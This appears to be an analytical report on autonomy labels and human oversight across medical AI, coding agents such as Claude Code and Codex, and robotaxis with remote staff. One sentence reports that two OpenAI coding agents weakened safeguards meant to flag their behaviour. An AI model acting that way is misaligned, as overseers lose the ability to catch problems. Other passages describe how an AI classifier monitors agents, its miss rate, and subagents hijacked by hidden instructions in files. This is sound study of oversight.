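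Responsibility is less clear, as the taxonomy doesn't assign legal liability. Since 2019, AMA policy has been that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. Yet Richard Frank, who helped lead the group that drafted the taxonomy, told the AMA that autonomous devices will remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician". A developer could cite that to blame a physician who accepted a bad recommendation.

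The 2026 revision may increase physicians' exposure to liability at Level III. Under the earlier wording, in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, physicians had to act to contest what the software had started. The new wording calls for them to oversee the software and review its performance, which makes it harder for them to argue that they had no reason to check it.

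None of the labels covers how closely the physician reviews a recommendation. One clinic could spend five minutes on each Level I recommendation and another could spend five seconds, and both would bill under the same code.

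## Labels and human involvement in AI agents

The user of an AI agent can change their own role during a task, for example by approving every action at first and turning approvals off ten minutes later. The product's name and any label on it stay the same, just as medical software keeps its billing category however a clinic uses it.

### Who supervises an agent

The person supervising an AI agent is usually the customer. Claude Code, for example, is an Anthropic agent that writes and tests software, and by default its user approves what it does. A vendor that promises "human approval" is therefore promising an approval button, and the customer decides whether to read the request before pressing it. Similarly, owners of Teslas with "(Supervised)" software have to supervise it themselves.

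One person may also supervise several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that more than 10% of people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), over two thirds of OpenAI's own researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four simultaneous agents. The researchers' agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. At that rate, a researcher who did nothing but watch for eight hours would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of the agents' work.

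A coding agent that waits for approval usually inconveniences only its user, while a robotaxi that waits for an answer may block a street. An agent can delete files or send an email before anyone watching has time to react, so for actions like these, approval in advance protects people better than monitoring does.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that the word "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Neither definition covers what the user has to do. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure of their role, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

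### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) built the five-level scale that Liu and colleagues later adopted. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", so their levels, like SAE's, describe a system's design. To show how the levels differ, they imagine asking the same agent at each level to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT.

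| Level and user's role | What the user does during the request | Controls the product must have | Examples as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Plans the research and calls on the agent for search terms, summaries or code | User-managed planning, and a request or approval before the agent acts | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2, collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the others | Handover in both directions and a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
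| 3, consultant | Comments on the plan and the sources, and leaves the agent to make the changes | Ways to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot's agent |
| 4, approver | Supplies passwords and confirms the format of the final report | Approval requests for consequential actions, with conditions the user can set | Devin, Manus |
| 5, observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

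Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from what it can do. An agent that can only use a calculator may run in the background all day without supervision, with high autonomy but very little power. Another may be able to browse the web and run code but check with its user before each step. The distinction is useful because vendors often present greater autonomy as evidence of a better product, even though they may have only removed a confirmation screen.

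An agent's autonomy level is the same whether its observer reads the log every minute or never opens it. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at Level 4, and note that moving from Level 4 to Level 5 may hardly change the risk. An agent that can earn money by itself once its user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that doesn't need the click.

### Autonomy certificates

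Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates". Each would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and instructions and the environment it works in. The process would have four steps:

1. The developer gives the body a private working version of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher.
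2. The body runs its own tests.
3. It issues the certificate or asks for a revised agent or case.
4. The developer renews the certificate if it changes the agent's specifications or moves the agent to a new environment.

The body issuing the certificates could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit evaluator such as METR, or a company. Other developers could use the certificates to predict which agents would work well together. For example, a group of only Level 1 agents would achieve nothing, because every agent would be waiting for instructions.

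Feng and colleagues suggest assessing an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at Level 5. Otherwise a person, or another AI system standing in for one, helps it. The helper starts by answering approval requests, then gives advice, and becomes more involved each round until the agent passes. The evaluators classify the agent by the help it needed.

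An agent's autonomy level depends on the pass mark. Suppose an agent completes 60% of the tasks alone, 80% with approvals and 90% with advice as well. It would be at Level 5 if the pass mark were 50%, Level 4 if it were 75% and Level 3 if it were 85%.

The test also conflicts with the definition. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice that developers can make separately from capability, but their test partly measures capability. A weak agent whose developer gave it no way to accept help would fail the first round, and the later rounds couldn't raise its score. It would get no level, although anyone who used it would clearly be an observer. Since the procedure is only a sketch, the best remedy is probably to record what input an agent requests or accepts separately from how often it succeeds.

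A certificate would be most useful to someone who wants to know the worst case, such as an employer deciding what to allow on its network. It would be less informative about a product with several settings. If users can turn off all approvals, the certificate would have to cover that setting, even for users who approve every action.

### Permission modes, step by step

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several such settings in Claude Code. Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug and then to "clean up old branches", meaning abandoned parallel versions of the code. The agent reads the project's files, edits one and runs the tests. It then tries to delete branches from the team's shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Anthropic's log of real incidents includes a similar deletion.

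| Step | Ask each time (the default) | Approve a class of actions | Run without asking | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's files | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit a file in the project | Asks | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Run the tests | Asks | Runs | Runs | An AI model decides |
| Delete shared branches | Asks | Asks | Runs | An AI model decides |
| Approval requests to the user | 3 | 1 | 0 | Usually 0 |

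In the second mode, the user has already told Claude Code to always allow edits and the test command. That choice was an approval, but a count of approvals during this task would not include it, because the user made it beforehand, possibly weeks earlier and for a different task.

The command that lets Claude Code run without asking for permission includes the word "dangerously", and Anthropic considers it unsafe in most situations. A safer way to reduce permission requests is a sandbox, an isolated area that limits the damage the agent can do. But users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and tasks that need network access break the isolation.

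Auto mode produces as few requests as running without asking, but it would probably stop the deletion, because the instruction "clean up old branches" doesn't clearly authorise it. A user could truthfully report zero interventions in either mode, even though only auto mode checks for dangerous actions.

Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of the approval requests they see. It treats this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. That is plausible, since reviewers also defer to other automated systems, but a high acceptance rate, like a low override rate, could also mean that most of the proposed actions were fine.

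### One coding agent, several labels

Other scales are based on the agent's role instead of the user's. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the vehicle levels to AI systems in general. At Level 1, the system only supports what a person is doing, like a grammar checker whose corrections need the writer's approval. At Level 3, it works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand control back. At Level 4, it works alone continuously within constraints, but a person can override it. At Level 5, it has full autonomy in all conditions.

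Liu and colleagues combine the user's role with risk. For coding assistants, they add four "deployment models", ranging from suggesting code to working on live business systems, and assign each a risk tier from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

Performance scales leave out the human role. METR rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate.

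Here is how an imaginary coding agent might rate on each scale, based on the scale's published descriptions. The agent plans its own work and runs for more than half an hour at a time, and its user can interrupt it.

| Scale | Asks before every action | Asks only before risky actions | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Closest to Level 1 | Level 4 | Closest to Level 5 |
| Mirsky | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
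| Liu and colleagues' deployment models | Tier 2 | Tier 2 or 3 | Tier 2 or 3 |
| METR's task length | One score | The same score | The same score |

On one scale, "Level 4" means that the user must approve risky actions, and on another it means that the agent runs continuously. If the agent could also reach live business systems, it would be in Tier 3 in all three columns under Liu and colleagues' deployment models, because these depend heavily on what the agent can damage. The METR score is constant because METR tests models without human help, so it reflects what the agent could do alone rather than what its user allows.

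Feng and colleagues' scale is the most useful of the four for learning about the human role, but two of its ratings are approximate. The agent that asks before every action is only roughly at Level 1, because it makes its own plan and a Level 1 user does the planning. The agent that never asks isn't strictly at Level 5, because its user can interrupt and redirect it, while a Level 5 user can only switch it off.

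Turning off permission requests doesn't necessarily stop an agent from consulting its user. If the agent pauses to offer a choice between two approaches, the user is acting as a consultant, which is Level 3. The agent could have a lower level than one that asks permission for risky actions but never asks for advice, so a single number can't represent both kinds of involvement.

### How developers use these settings

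Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes what users do in unusual detail. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from software that customers had built on its models.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. People with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns for people with around ten sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, stops with a question or the user interrupts it.

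Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring. The two trends fit this explanation but don't establish it. People who disliked Claude Code probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. The interruption rate also depends on turn length. If experienced users' turns were twice as long, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per hour of work than interrupting 5% of the shorter ones.

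Users also interrupted agents for many reasons largely unrelated to catching dangerous actions. The most common reason, given in 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, so a count of interruptions alone would miss much of the human involvement. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while requests for approval or confirmation accounted for only 11%.

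Anthropic's staff provide some evidence that people can intervene less without getting worse results. Between August and December 2025, their average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's engineers may be better than most people at knowing when to step in.

#### Human involvement in customers' software

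In the customers' software, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. People seemed to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% of calls for complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

These percentages are rough. Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as involving a human when none was involved, so Anthropic treats the percentages as upper bounds. But Anthropic can't see whether a customer's employee checks the result later, so some calls that seemed to involve nobody may have had a reviewer. Long coding jobs are also overrepresented because each produces many tool calls.

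Anthropic argues from its findings that governments should not require people to approve every action, since this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents and has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the 93% acceptance rate gives the argument some support. Anthropic would prefer regulators to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in, but none of its figures directly measures this. For example, a user who has turned on automatic approval may be watching closely or not at all.

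People have since delegated more work to agents. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Anthropic, which later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, says users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Its February figures may understate how much people now leave agents to work alone.

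### OpenAI's 46% "unaided"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate to them with no human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

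"Unaided" describes only the period between delegating the task and getting the result. A person has already chosen the task, decided that an agent could probably do it and written the instructions. Someone may then spend an hour checking the result. The 46% is therefore a share of the tasks researchers chose to delegate, not of all OpenAI's research.

Changes in what researchers delegate could also raise the figure. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and the share of monitoring tasks rose from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate.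 Agents have probably improved too, but the figures don't show by how much.

For the company's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Such exclusions can greatly raise the reported success rate. If agents received 1,000 tasks, the classifier could not judge 300, and agents completed 322 of the other 700 unaided, the reported rate would be 46%, although agents had verifiably completed only 32% of all tasks unaided. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so this example may not apply to OpenAI's 46% figure.

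The September report also shows why it matters whether a success rate includes tasks completed with human help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A company that counted all successes could report more than twice the rate of one that counted only unaided successes, even if their agents performed identically.

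To compare the 46% with another company's figure, a reader would need to know:

- whether approving a request or answering a question counts as an intervention, or only correcting the agent's work
- how many tasks the company left out because it could not judge the outcome
- how many of the other 54% succeeded with help and how many failed
- what kinds of tasks people delegated
- how long people spent writing instructions and checking results

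The third item matters a great deal for planning staff. The agents would be very useful if 40 of the other 54 tasks in every hundred needed only a short answer from a person, but if all 54 failed after hours of work, someone would have to find the failures and redo the tasks.

Anthropic has published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the calculation weights tasks by how long people would spend on them. Anthropic's figure can therefore include tasks that a person helped with, while OpenAI's 46% excludes them, so the two figures can't be used to judge which company's agents need less help.

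Still, OpenAI has published more about human intervention than the seven vehicle companies that refused to give Senator Markey their rates. It gave separate results by task length and type, and warned readers about the changing mix of tasks. The headline figure would be much more useful with a clear definition of "intervention" next to it.

### When an agent supervises another agent

Feng and colleagues define an agent's "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which may be a person or another AI system, so a medical agent's user could be a chatbot. If the chatbot approves everything the medical agent does, the medical agent is at Level 4 and has an "approver", even if no person has seen any of its actions.

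Large jobs can involve several layers of agents. Suppose a person gives a goal to a coordinating agent and then only reads its log. The coordinator divides the work among ten other agents and approves their risky actions. Each of the ten is at Level 4, while the coordinator is at Level 5. From the person's point of view, the whole system is at Level 5, so anyone who wants to know how involved people are needs the top agent's label. Liu and colleagues reach a similar result by giving a group of agents the highest risk tier of any member.

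Claude Code's auto mode shows how software can replace an approver. An AI classifier checks actions that could do real damage before they run. Its first stage is quick and deliberately cautious. If that stage flags an action, a slower stage reasons about whether the user authorised it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve a dangerous action.

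When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. A person becomes involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If Claude Code is running without an interface for asking a person, it stops instead. Most sessions could therefore be "monitored" from start to finish by the classifier alone.

Using a classifier to review requests can work well, because it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's tests, the full process blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, but it let through 17% of the dangerous ones, or about nine of 52 real cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These cases also include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so they don't measure how the classifier handles dangers that everyone overlooked.

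Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement on running without checks but arguably a step backwards from careful manual approval. Which comparison is fairer depends on how carefully people read approval requests. Testing users on the same 52 actions, mixed with hundreds of harmless ones, would help measure this.

Delegation between agents creates another weakness because the receiving agent treats the coordinator's instructions as if they came from the user, so a task that no person requested can look fully authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the coordinator delegates it, while the link to the user's original request is still visible. It also checks the receiving agent's actions before the results return, in case hidden instructions in a file or web page have hijacked that agent. If this second check finds a problem, auto mode warns the coordinator, which is also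 software.

An automatic monitor is also of little use if the agents it watches can switch it off. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. Auto mode's default rules require the classifier to block an agent's attempts to disable logs or change its own permissions. But the classifier has to detect the attempt, and a person may not learn of it unless blocks accumulate.

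## What labels do to trust and behaviour

Vague labels do harm mainly when people rely on them. To find out how much people rely on them, researchers have to measure separately three things that studies often mix: what people believe a label means, how much they say they trust the machine, and what they do. A driver may know that "(Supervised)" means they must watch the road, tell a pollster that the car makes them nervous, and still read messages at 60 mph.

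*Acceptance and Trust* (2023), a study of drivers' first contact with automated vehicles, uses "trust" for an attitude to a technology and "acceptance" for whether people use it. The two can differ even within one person. A study cited in *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) includes a driver's admission in its title, "I over-trust Autopilot". A clearer name would probably not help that driver much, since they already knew they were relying on the system too heavily, but it could help someone who has never read the manual.

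### Calibrated trust

Trust in a machine is calibrated when people rely on it as much as its reliability justifies. They can rely on it too much, as when a driver looks away from the road in a Level 2 car, or too little, as when a passenger refuses to board a robotaxi that is safer than the alternative.

More trust is not always an improvement. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) cites research in which giving people more information about an automated system increased their trust, and other research in which it brought their trust to the appropriate level. These outcomes are not the same, since good information about a system that often fails should make people trust it less.

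Drivers learn little about a system's limits from experience when its errors are rare. Suppose a Level 2 system makes a dangerous error once every 5,000 miles on average. After 1,000 miles, about 82% of drivers will not have seen one, so they have little reason to doubt a name that implies the car can drive without supervision.

First impressions of a system may also affect people's behaviour for longer than their opinions. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 people 30 videos of situations in which a driver might have to take over from an automated car. The system's accuracy was 95%, 80% or 70%. One group started with too much trust in the system and the other with too little. Participants' stated trust quickly adjusted to match the system's accuracy, but their behaviour still depended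 on which group they had started in.

This was a small study in which people watched videos, and it didn't test product names. But it is a good reason to be careful with surveys, because people may give sensible answers about a system while still acting on their first impression of it.

### What drivers infer from a name

The best-known evidence about names comes from a survey of 2,005 drivers that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit funded by car insurers, ran in October and November 2018. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes it as a nationally representative telephone survey about which activities people thought were safe while a Level 2 system was running. The institute had already released the results in 2019.

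The survey covered five names: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, and Traffic Jam Assist, which both Audi and Acura used. AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get ‘Confused’ by Vehicle Automation Technology* reports that interviewers asked each person about two names chosen at random, without mentioning the brands or describing the systems. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, according to InsideEVs' *IIHS*. The institute found that, of the five names, "Autopilot" made drivers most likely to call an activity safe "for every behavior measured", Sumagaysay (2019) writes in *Study*.

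Choosing the names at random was a strength of the survey. About 800 people judged each one, so the 48% has a margin of error of roughly 3.5 percentage points. However, many drivers in 2018 would have recognised "Autopilot" as Tesla's even though the interviewers didn't mention the company, so their answers may reflect years of news about Tesla as well as the word itself.

The survey also measured only beliefs. Most respondents who said they could let go of the wheel would never drive a Tesla, and those who did would see its warnings. The poll of buyers that Tesla's own expert presented in the California case suggests that some people are still confused after buying the car. Neither survey shows how often confused owners stop watching the road.

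Training may correct false beliefs without changing behaviour. The trained doctors in Pakistan still followed some of the AI's bad advice. To learn whether a new name or a dealership lesson makes drivers more attentive, researchers would have to record where drivers look and how quickly they take over, since a questionnaire would mostly show whether they remembered the lesson.

### Autonowashing

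Liza Dixon, who studies how people interact with machines, coined the word "autonowashing" in her 2020 paper of that name. It means making "unverified or misleading claims" about how much human supervision a system needs, according to the definition reproduced by the consultancy Guidehouse Insights. Dixon modelled the word on "greenwashing", the practice of making a product sound better for the environment than it is.

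Dixon argues that marketing and news coverage affect what users think a system can do, and that those beliefs affect how they use it. The IIHS survey is decent evidence for the first claim. The second is plausible, but it needs evidence about what people do at the wheel.

Her definition includes unverified claims, so a company can't defend itself by saying that its claim may turn out to be true. This makes sense for a safety feature, because the driver has to decide now whether to watch the road. It also makes the term very broad, since a company could be autonowashing even if it honestly believes its untested claims.

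The term fits robotaxis less well. Dixon was concerned with people who have to supervise a machine and may not realise it, whereas a robotaxi passenger has nothing to supervise. If a company calls its service "fully autonomous" and leaves out its remote staff, passengers may be wrong about who can help them or see them, but they aren't neglecting a duty. They can decide whether to take the ride, but they can't make it safer by paying more attention.

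### Surveys of trust in robotaxis

Most Americans say they would rather not take such a ride. YouGov asked 1,002 US adults about driverless taxis and found that:

- 40% trusted them "not at all" and 34% "not very much"
- 18% trusted them "a fair amount" and 4% "a great deal"
- 53% would not feel comfortable in one under any circumstances
- 78% would choose a taxi with a human driver at the same price and convenience

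People who have ridden in a robotaxi are more positive about them. In 2024, the market-research company J.D. Power found that people were sceptical until they tried one (Hope, 2024, *Self-Driving Taxis Gain Trust Among Users*). The experience of riding probably explains some of this, but people who dislike the idea rarely book a ride, so a survey of riders leaves out most of the sceptics.

Surveys presented as measuring behaviour often measure intentions. US DOT's *Prioritize Reliability and Safety in Design to Foster Situation Trust* (2026) summarises a German survey of 205 people, in which trust in the technology in a given situation had the most influence on "risk taking behavior". The researchers used online questionnaires, so they measured what people said they would do.

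These polls provide little evidence about the effect of remote staff. Someone who prefers a human driver may want better driving, help with a suitcase or a person to blame if something goes wrong, and a remote assistant could provide only some of these.

### Does it help to know that someone is standing by?

The evidence on this question is thin. None of the studies below compared real robotaxi passengers who were told about remote staff with passengers who were not.

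The closest large experiment tested the effect of having an employee on board. In *Exploring the general acceptance factor for shared automated vehicles*, Aasvik and colleagues (2025) described a future self-driving minibus to 1,902 people in Norway. For half of them, the description included a steward. Average acceptance on a five-point scale was almost the same in both groups, at 3.27 with the steward and 3.28 without.

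The researchers suggest that people may have expected someone to supervise the bus anyway, perhaps from a remote operations centre. If so, many passengers would not be surprised to learn about remote staff. But the experiment didn't test this, because no respondents read that the bus had no remote supervision. Most respondents were men, and only 5% were under 30.

Other studies suggest that people value having someone who can step in. *Trust is Good, Control is Better* (Keller et al., 2021) asked people to choose between imaginary taxis that differed in price and in three kinds of control. Price mattered most, followed by whether someone could intervene, who or what was piloting the taxi, and whether the interior was monitored. Preferences varied widely, so the same disclosure could attract some passengers and put off others.

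In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, about 58% of respondents preferred remote driving to autonomous driving. McKinsey's *Remote driving gains traction* adds that 48% thought remote driving adapted better to unexpected situations, while 35% thought autonomous driving did. Waymo stresses that its remote assistants don't directly control its cars, but many customers might find direct control reassuring. Still, most of the respondents had probably never used either service, and a short survey question is unlikely to convey the risks of a slow connection.

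Brandt, Wilbrink and Oehl (2024), in *Transparent internal human-machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles*, asked 49 people to imagine that their driverless shuttle had stopped behind a parked car. Each person saw five versions of the shuttle's passenger screen in random order, and rated how well they understood the shuttle and could predict what it would do.

| What the screen showed | Average understanding score |
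|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.78 |
| "Obstacle detected" | 3.39 |
| The same, plus a message that the shuttle had requested remote help | 3.56 |
| The same, plus the expected delay | 3.86 |
| The same, plus the next steps in the remote support | 4.13 |

The explanation of the obstacle made the biggest difference. Neither the message about requesting help nor the list of next steps produced a statistically significant gain over the screen before it. With only 49 people, the study could easily have missed a small effect. It also didn't measure whether the messages made people trust the shuttle more or want to ride in it. Participants saw all five screens, so they may have guessed that the researchers expected the fuller ones to score higher.

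### Does "reviewed by a human" make decisions more acceptable?

The evidence on automated advice is better. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks. In the first stage, 27 bankers assessed personal loans as possible investments, before and after seeing an AI system's estimate of the risk. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases but were about as accurate.

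In the second stage, customers at the bank's branches decided which of ten loans to invest in. They then received advice and could change their minds. The researchers randomly gave each customer one of three versions:

- advice from the AI alone
- advice from a banker who had worked with the AI
- the same advice as in the second version, described as coming from a banker, with no mention of the AI

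Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans. Hiding the AI's part made no significant difference. The researchers considered a fourth version that hid the banker's part, but rejected it as ethically risky because the banker had the final say.

The AI and the bankers gave different recommendations on two of the ten loans, so the advice itself might have explained some of the effect. To rule this out, the researchers ran an online experiment in which everyone received identical advice, and the results were consistent with the earlier ones. A human's involvement seemed to make people feel more comfortable with the advice. The researchers found no evidence that people followed the banker's version because they thought it was better.

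In the branches, this extra reliance left customers better off, but their trust wasn't calibrated because it didn't come from a judgement about quality. A similar label might increase reliance just as much on advice that a banker had approved in 1.2 seconds. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks more generally whether oversight reduces the risks of AI or merely induces unwarranted trust.

People may also react differently to being refused a loan than to being given advice. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands gave over 1,000 people scenarios about online dating and shares. People readily accepted an algorithm's decisions if they expected to benefit, according to AIhub's *benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023). If this holds for lending, the people who care most about human review will be those the algorithm has refused, and a study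 of satisfied customers would miss them.

### Passengers who fall asleep

Robotaxi passengers sometimes learn about remote staff when one of them tries to wake them up. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes a Los Angeles man, Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep during a six-minute Waymo ride home. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended.

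Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about unresponsive Waymo passengers in the company's first nine months there, or about one every three days. If the remote assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital, according to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 cases in 2025, but San Francisco would not give reporters a figure and the companies don't publish any.

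Falling asleep in a driverless taxi isn't misuse, and it is consistent with calibrated trust in the car, because the passenger has no driving to do. The same nap in the driver's seat of a "(Supervised)" Tesla could be fatal. The taxi passenger's only mistake might be not realising that a person will try to wake them at the end of the ride and may call an ambulance if they don't answer.

Passengers seem to differ in how much they know about the staff behind the car. One frequent rider in Los Angeles pressed the call button to report that she had brought dog mess into the car on her shoe, so she knew she could reach somebody. Others behave as though nobody could see them, although staff can look through the cabin cameras. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reports that Waymo disabled a car and alerted police about two 15-year-olds who were allegedly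 drinking and firing toy guns from it. The teenagers may not have expected anyone to notice, or may not have cared.

Kasendar said the response made him even more likely to use Waymo. He is only one satisfied customer, but his reaction shows that learning about remote staff doesn't always put people off.

The human role can also disappear when others retell a story. The OECD's *Sleeping Robotaxi Passengers Trigger Emergency Responses and Strain First Responders* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, attributes the 911 calls to "AI systems", but according to the news reports, remote staff made them. Anyone who read only the database entry would get a false idea of how the service works, through no fault of Waymo's.

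### Were people deceived, or did they misread ordinary support work?

In early 2026 the public learned that Waymo had remote assistants in the Philippines and that seven companies would not disclose how often their staff helped. Axios reported in March that much of the concern was that distant supervisors might endanger passengers, other drivers or national security.

One view is that companies deceived people by advertising "fully autonomous" cars, which customers reasonably took to mean that the cars needed no human help. The IIHS survey makes this plausible, because it found that many drivers assume a system can do what its name suggests. However, Waymo had publicly described its remote assistance in 2024, so it hadn't kept the staff secret, although few passengers read a company's technical blog.

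According to the other account, people mistook ordinary support work for remote driving. Waymo's assistants answer questions from the car and don't steer it in normal service. Journalists added to the confusion by calling them "operators". Even the Axios article explaining that they don't directly control the cars used the word in its headline. This account fits Tesla much less well, because its remote staff can drive. It also doesn't explain why some people who understand the assistants' role still object to it, perhaps because of the school bus in Austin.

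Both accounts could be true of the same person, who might have thought in January that nobody helped the cars and in March that somebody in Manila was steering them. The evidence needed to separate the two accounts is fairly clear:

| Evidence | Expected if companies deceived people | Expected if people misread support work |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers' beliefs before February 2026 | Most thought that nobody helped the cars | Most assumed that some remote support existed |
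| Their beliefs after the news | Closer to the truth | Many wrongly thought that Waymo's staff steered |
| Effect of an accurate description on people who had seen only the advertising | Fewer are willing to ride | Little change |
| Effect of an accurate description on people who had seen the news | Little change | More are willing to ride |

Asking people today what they believed in January 2026 would not work well, because the news has probably affected their memories. Researchers could use earlier surveys, if any asked the right questions, or interview people who missed the story. Booking figures would help only a little, because Waymo was expanding so quickly that total bookings could have kept rising even if the news had driven away thousands of customers.

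An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the company's advertising or a typical news report, either alone or followed by an accurate description of what the staff do. They could then ask what each person believed and offer everyone a real ride, to measure behaviour as well as opinion. Reliably detecting a fall in acceptance from 50% to 40% would require about 400 people in each of the four groups, or about 1,600 in total, which is fewer than the IIHS interviewed in 2018.

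The description would also have to include how often staff help, since people might reasonably accept staff answering a car's question once a week but object if it happened every mile. Only the companies have that figure. For now, the second account seems right about what Waymo's assistants do, and many fears of remote steering at Waymo were probably mistaken. But Waymo made those fears harder to correct by advertising full autonomy while keeping its intervention rate secret.

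## What a standard disclosure of the human role would contain

Anyone who wants to describe a company's remote staff accurately needs figures that most companies keep private. They also need a standard format, or each company will go on choosing the figures that make its machines look most independent. The form below, a human-role disclosure, is this report's own synthesis, and no regulator or company has adopted it. It draws on several earlier proposals:

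- The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven vehicle companies how often staff help, how often their input changes the vehicle's plan, where they work and how slow the connection is.
- The Reason Foundation, which opposed California's staffing bill, named requests for help per hour, trip or mile as measures of performance that the bill ignored.
- Feng and colleagues proposed that developers renew an agent's autonomy certificate whenever its specifications or surroundings change.
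- Koopman separated people who must notice trouble from people who only answer requests.

Markey wants stricter regulation and the Reason Foundation doesn't, so it is encouraging that both consider the frequency of requests relevant.

### Eight fields and the failures they prevent

| Field | What the company states | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and powers | Each role a person can have during a task, and the most that person can do | A company calls a remote driver an "assistance operator", as Tesla did after the Houston crash |
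| Watching or answering | Whether people in each role watch continuously or only respond to requests | A passenger assumes somebody will notice a hazard that the car misses |
| Machines per person | Machines in service for each person on duty, in the median hour and the busiest hour | A payroll total that includes people at home in bed looks like generous staffing |
| Interventions | The number of each type, over a fixed amount of work | A company leaves out the people who do most of the work, as Presto did |
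| Response time | The median and the 95th percentile, which 5% of responses exceed | An average of "seconds" hides a long queue |
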